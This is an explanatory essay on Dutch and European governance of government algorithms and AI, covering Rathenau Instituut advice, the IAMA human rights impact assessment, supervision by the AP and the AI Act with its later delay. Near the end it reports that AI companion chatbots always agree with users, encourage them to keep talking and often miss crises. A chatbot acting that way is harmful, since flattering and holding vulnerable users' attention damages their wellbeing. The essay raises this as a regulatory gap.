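Politicians wanted a guarantee that government algorithms would never discriminate. In a November message, *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), the Rathenau Instituut told them that agencies could not give one. The institute went further in its February message, *Data-ethiek* (2023), listed earlier as *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*. Safeguards help, but they can rarely remove all risk of discrimination, hacking or loss of privacy, so politicians have to decide openly which risks are acceptable.

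Bias tests show why technicians can't settle this for them. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 people in group A and 50 in group B have made an error. With perfect predictions, an agency that checked 50 people from each group would find all the errors in group B but only half of those in group A. If it instead gave everyone who made an error the same chance of being checked, it would select twice as many people from group A as from group B. Each method is fair in one sense and unfair in another, and the institute wanted agencies to tell parliament which one they use.

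The message also describes a gap in the protection that human involvement offers. European privacy law restricts decisions made entirely by computer. Dutch agencies mostly use learning systems for an earlier step, such as selecting people for a fraud investigation, and an official then investigates and decides. The official can explain the decision, but often can't explain why the system selected that person. The institute asked for clearer rules on this. It also suggested that government tell citizens when an algorithm has played a part, and take on some of the burden of proof when someone alleges discrimination.

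Admitting that some risk will remain is honest, but an agency could use it as an excuse. The institute's answer was to publish impact assessments, so that parliament can see how an agency reached its conclusion. The Staatscommissie is more sceptical about profiling itself. Its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) expresses great concern about data-driven profiling by government bodies, but sees a use for data in mapping and reducing inequality if the people concerned explicitly consent and help to develop the policy.

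### The human rights impact assessment

The main Dutch tool for making these trade-offs is the IAMA. Janneke Gerards and colleagues at Utrecht University developed it for the Ministry of the Interior in 2021, and a second version followed in February 2026. *Algoritmes afwegen* uses the IAMA's division of human rights into privacy, equality, freedom and procedural rights, and recommends that agencies use the tool.

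The 2021 version takes a team of policymakers, lawyers, data specialists and others through four parts. Take a municipality that wants an algorithm to choose which benefit recipients to check:

1. **Why?** The team writes down the problem, the aim, the public values involved and the legal basis. "Reducing errors in payments" would lead to a different system from "catching fraudsters".
2. **What?** It examines the data and the algorithm. If officials used to check some neighbourhoods more than others, the records will show more errors there.
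3. **How?** It decides what officials will do with the results, when they can overrule them, what citizens will hear, and how the municipality will evaluate the system.
4. **Which rights?** It identifies the human rights at stake, any specific legislation on them and how serious the intrusion is. It then asks whether the system serves its aim and works, whether a milder method would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

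The fourth part contains the two tests from the SyRI case, and the answers depend on the earlier parts. For example, a team cannot sensibly claim that the algorithm's benefits outweigh the intrusion if it has no evidence that the algorithm finds more errors than random checks.

According to the Rathenau Instituut, such assessments are useful because they get developers, policymakers and managers to think about citizens' rights early, but they do not replace the political choice. The institute found that assessments in practice often left out part of the proportionality test. In its 2023 message, it asked members of parliament to check whether an assessment includes the cost of safeguards such as extra data scientists, covers the option of using no algorithm, and gives enough information on how well the system works. It wanted agencies to repeat assessments regularly, since some effects appear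 only once a system is in use.

### Do assessments become paperwork?

Van Eck raised this objection in May 2021, while the IAMA was still in development. She was interviewing municipalities at the time, and some told her they could no longer bear to hear the words "impact assessment". She told the Eerste Kamer that they wanted to discuss whether they needed a system and which public value it served, but that a form could end that discussion and turn them into accountants ticking boxes. She still considered such assessments a good way forward, and mentioned a Danish version that tests a system against the principles of good administration.

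Her evidence is anecdotal, but the findings of *Algoritmes afwegen* point to the same conclusion. Three agencies assessed their own systems, and all three approved them. They may have been right, but the result suggests that an agency's own assessment is a weak check unless someone else reads it.

A more basic problem is that many algorithms are not assessed at all. In 2022 the House of Representatives adopted a motion to make the IAMA compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen replied in the Ministry of the Interior's letter of 7 October 2022 that the IAMA or something similar would become more binding "in due course", in step with the coming AI Act. Meanwhile, she would ask about 20 public authorities to try it on one algorithm. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organisations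 had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used.

A legal duty would probably raise that number, but it would not make the assessments more honest, and it could produce more of the box-ticking that the municipalities complained about. Publishing the assessments, as the institute asked in 2023, would do more to improve their quality, because journalists, members of parliament and the people affected could then challenge a weak argument. Outsiders would still need the time and expertise to read them, and they cannot order an agency to stop.

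## Who should supervise AI, and are the European rules enough?

A supervisory body can order an organisation to stop using an algorithm if it has the legal power and enough staff to find the problem. At least 22 Dutch bodies deal with algorithms, and the AP has coordinated them since January 2023. The Rathenau Instituut wants stronger supervisory bodies and supports European rules for AI, but Kool and her co-authors doubt that the rules are precise enough to enforce.

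### What the institute told Brussels in 2020

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, setting out its ideas before proposing a law. It wanted to invest in AI research and regulate applications according to their risk. The Rathenau Instituut (2020) replied on 15 May with seven recommendations. The response lists no authors, so Kool's contribution is unknown, but its sources include two texts she had signed, *Directed digitalisation* and the 2019 article on ethics codes.

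The institute welcomed the combination of innovation policy with protection for citizens, and the Commission's ambition to lead international work on ethical AI. It was less happy that the White Paper started from a list of sectors where AI could be useful, such as health care and energy, and did not specify the problems in those sectors. The institute pointed out that many AI projects in health care fail because developers know too little about local conditions and have too little contact with doctors and patients. It also asked the Commission to check whether existing law keeps hacking tools and biometric software out of the wrong hands.

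The last recommendation was about regulation. The institute did not reject sorting AI by risk, but it gave three warnings:

- Even systems labelled low-risk should pass a proportionality review, because a harmless system can become riskier once someone finds a new use for its data.
- The law has to be clear. When it is vague, developers don't necessarily choose the strictest reading.
- Legislators should keep the option of banning some uses outright, such as facial recognition in public spaces.

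The EU later partly followed the third warning. The AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public spaces, with exceptions for serious crimes. The EU did not follow the first warning, since the Act sets almost no requirements for low-risk systems. A Dutch agency must still respect human rights when it uses such a system, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check this beforehand.

### The AP as coordinator

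The Dutch government acted before the European law was in place. Partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, the coalition promised in its December 2021 agreement to create an algorithm supervisor that would guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and secrecy. A year later, state secretary Van Huffelen gave the job to the AP in a letter (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The AP was to look for risks that cut across sectors, help supervisory bodies work together, and agree with them on how to interpret the rules.

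The AP received 1 million euros for coordination in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026. Nas and Ouburg (2022) calculated in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, their advice to the ministry, that 1 million euros would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff. They expected no visible improvement in supervision in the first year, because the money would go into sharing knowledge and cooperation. The AP also received 2.61 million euros a year to enforce privacy law on government algorithms, more than it received for coordination in 2023.

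The ministry had considered other designs, including a complaints desk and a shared database of cases. The experts it consulted thought these would cost too much and that citizens already had too many desks to choose from. Many of them also said no single body could supervise all AI, because judging the risk of a system takes knowledge of the sector that uses it.

Other supervisory bodies therefore kept all their powers. If a hospital uses an algorithm on patient data, both the health inspectorate and the AP may be able to act, and they have to agree who does what. Members of parliament asked whether the AP could force a decision in such a case. Van Huffelen replied in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2023) that it could not. The new coordination department gave the AP no extra power over algorithms that use no personal data.

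### The dispute over a separate supervisor

The argument about this arrangement began before the AP had its new task. In 2019 the interior ministry commissioned a study of who supervised government algorithms. Frissen, van Eck and Drouen (2019), in *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid*, found no gaps in the legal powers of the supervisory bodies. They reasoned that an algorithm is one of the tools an agency uses to do its job, so whoever supervises the job can also examine the algorithm. They advised against a separate supervisor for the time being and recommended looking at the question again after two years.

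The same study shows why legal powers were not enough. Interviewees told the researchers that no supervisory body was yet investigating government algorithms systematically, although several had included the subject in their plans. The researchers had only eight weeks and looked mainly at central government, so they could say little about municipalities.

Utrecht professor Albert Meijer reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He told the Eerste Kamer in May 2021 that what matters is how an organisation uses an algorithm, and that the inspectorates for education, health care and justice are best placed to judge this in their own fields. A centre of expertise could help them, he said. He opposed a separate algorithm supervisor unless it worked constantly with the other bodies, which is close to the role the AP got.

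Some members of parliament found that role too weak. Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK complained in February 2023 that the government had created a supervisor that did not supervise, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the record of a House committee debate. He wanted inspectors who would walk into an organisation and demand to see its computers. The Christian Democrat Slootweg said the new body looked more like a centre of expertise, but he was willing to start there and give it stronger powers later. Leijten of the Socialist Party thought the Court of Audit might be a more logical choice because it already examined algorithms. She warned that the choice would be hard to reverse after years of work.

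Van Baarle was right about the coordination department. Frissen and colleagues had used the cabinet's own definition of supervision, which is collecting information on whether something meets the requirements, judging it, and intervening if necessary. The department can collect information and do some of the judging, but it can't intervene. His criticism applies less to the system as a whole, because the AP's privacy staff and the sector inspectorates can. Whether they do depends on their money, their expertise, and how much attention they give algorithms alongside their other work.

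The Rathenau Instituut's position is closest to Meijer's. Since 2017 it had asked for existing supervisory bodies to be strengthened, and Frissen and colleagues cited its 2019 call. In 2023 the government was considering a "rapid response team" on generative AI that might also intervene. Kool and her co-authors asked how this team would relate to the supervisory bodies and who would hold it to account. They also wanted the supervisory bodies to have enough resources and to act assertively, so they would probably think a coordinator with a few million euros is not enough.

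Slootweg asked whether any supervisor could do its job before the law specified what algorithms must comply with. The government was waiting for the AI Act to set most of those requirements.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements depend mainly on what a system is for:

| Category | Examples | Main requirements |
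|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; most emotion recognition at work or school | Nobody may sell or use these |
| High-risk | Deciding on benefits; selecting job applicants | Good data, documentation, human oversight, a check before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to know that AI is involved |
| Other | Spam filters | Almost none |

Marlies van Eck, who co-wrote the 2019 study, was pleased that the draft put benefits in the high-risk category. She told the Eerste Kamer that Dutch officials tended to think of benefit decisions as simple and saw no need to involve a person.

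Large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are hard to place in the table because the same model can help a pupil with homework or an official with a decision. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for these models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

### The 2023 study of generative AI

In December 2023, as the negotiators were finishing, the Rathenau Instituut published *Generatieve AI*, a short study for policymakers based on literature, interviews and workshops. The EPTA catalogue credits the institute, but the English edition lists Jurriën Hamer, Linda Kool, Bo Hijstek, Quirine van Eeden and Djurre Das as authors.

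Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system first has to assess whether it meets the requirements, or have an independent party do so. A supervisory body can later investigate that assessment and take the system off the market if it doesn't meet them. The European Parliament also wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because some risks appear only once a system is in use.

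Kool and her co-authors thought this could work in theory, but they saw three problems. Most developers and users know too little about human rights to check their own systems. Supervisory bodies would have far more companies to watch and would have to coordinate across several areas of law. The third, more fundamental problem was that the Act adds human rights to product safety law, which works with things an inspector can measure, such as the radiation from a smartphone. Human rights are open norms, and no agreed measurement shows when the risk of discrimination is low enough. They also asked who would have to find that risk acceptable.

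The institute's work on profiling had shown that a system can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. The authors expected that, in practice, standards organisations and courts would decide which test counts. They wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved in the standards. They also suggested that the EU could require a permit from a supervisory body before a system goes on sale, or at least a consultation for systems with a large impact. The final Act has no general permit system, and most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products.

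The authors recommended five courses of action to the Dutch government:

1. Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market.
2. Check whether other laws still work. Privacy law, for example, gives no special protection to data about a person's mood, which a chatbot can collect.
3. Invest in international agreements, since most developers are outside Europe.
4. Support socially responsible alternatives. One example was GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for which the government had set aside 13.5 million euros.
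5. Encourage public debate about which uses of generative AI are desirable.

The authors acknowledged that they could not analyse all the relevant policy. The list is more useful as a guide to where to look than as a legislative plan. The first item is the most concrete, but it too requires someone to decide what counts as harmful.

In the Rathenau Instituut's announcement of the study, Kool called on policymakers to act at once and left users to judge the technology for themselves until policy took effect. This was realistic for the months before the Act, but it asked a lot of users, because the study found that even developers have only a limited understanding of these models. A school deciding whether to use a chatbot, for example, can't test whether it discriminates.

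### Delay, and Dutch policy in 2026

The period Kool described has become longer. The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. This supports Kool and her co-authors' point about open norms, since turning such norms into something companies can test proved slow.

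The Act also leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, which member states had to name by August 2025. The Netherlands missed that deadline, and it needs its own law to give these authorities their powers.

Meanwhile, Dutch policy shifted towards growth. The Jetten cabinet's coalition agreement of January 2026 made AI and digitalisation one of four priorities for industrial policy. The coalition planned new computing infrastructure, wanted more organisations to use AI, and supported simpler privacy rules. It also promised to ban addictive and polarising algorithms.

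Kool's most recent signed advice, the Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* from early 2026, responds to these plans. She is the second of fifteen authors and probably led the work with the first, Bart Karstens, since most of the others are listed in roughly alphabetical order. *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* argues that encouraging organisations to adopt AI is not enough, and that government must also direct innovation towards social problems, help it fit into society and regulate its risks. Otherwise, it argues, society as a whole may gain too little.

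The authors accepted that Europe could perhaps simplify its digital laws, but not at the expense of citizens' rights, which they thought the proposed Omnibus would weaken. On social media, they gave priority to enforcing existing European laws. They wrote that supervisory bodies need more insight into how platforms recommend and spread content, and that policy should tackle the business models that reward companies for holding people's attention. In its June position paper on the proposed ban, the institute also favoured changing recommendation algorithms over prohibiting them.

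The final Omnibus relaxed the rules but also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The 2023 study had mentioned banning specific uses of deepfakes as one option. The 2026 advice was less supportive of such bans, on the grounds that they help counter the effects but don't address the source of the problem.

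AI companions, chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or therapist, are the clearest example of a gap in the Act. Its transparency rule is meant to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Users of a companion already know this, so the rule doesn't protect them from a chatbot that always agrees with them or encourages them to keep talking. The AP found in 2025 that such apps often fail to recognise a crisis. Karstens, Kool and their colleagues asked for extra legal protection and stricter requirements for mental health apps and for chatbots that imitate a dead relative.

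They based this partly on conversations with about 230 citizens, many of whom feared that companions would damage human relationships. Such conversations can reveal what worries people, but not how common the harm is. The authors acknowledged that research on how chatbots affect children's development is still limited.

### Should experiments come before rules?

The main objection to this approach is that legislators can't write good rules for a technology they have not yet seen in use. The history of the AI Act gives this some support. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add rules for large models late in the process. When the main high-risk requirements apply, the original proposal will be more than six years old. It might be better to begin with supervised experiments and legislate from the results. In 2019, Frissen and colleagues similarly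 advised the ministry to look into giving agencies legal room to experiment, so that agencies and supervisory bodies could learn from each other.

Critics also argue that rules burden innovation. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy objected that strict requirements for large models would hold back start-ups. Several of the seven Dutch supervisory bodies that met Van Huffelen in March 2023 had a related worry about adding national rules to European ones. They warned that companies might move to another member state and serve Dutch customers from there, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. Dutch consumers would then have less protection. This is a good argument for European rules over Dutch ones, but not for having no rules.

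The Rathenau Instituut has answered the point about timing by saying that many of the problems are old and that companies adapt to clear requirements. In its 2026 advice, it added that protection and simplicity can go together. For instance, if Europe restricted online tracking, it might need fewer complicated rules about what companies may do with the data.

This answer works well for government profiling, where the risks are familiar and people can't opt out. SyRI was in effect an experiment on citizens, and it ran for years before a court stopped it. The case for experiments is stronger for new products whose effects nobody knows yet, and the AI Act supports them by requiring member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision. The institute's answer is less convincing on cost. Clear rules may well be cheaper to follow than vague ones, but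 the AI Act's rules on discrimination are not yet clear, as Kool and her co-authors pointed out. A small company may therefore pay for legal advice and still be unsure whether its system complies.
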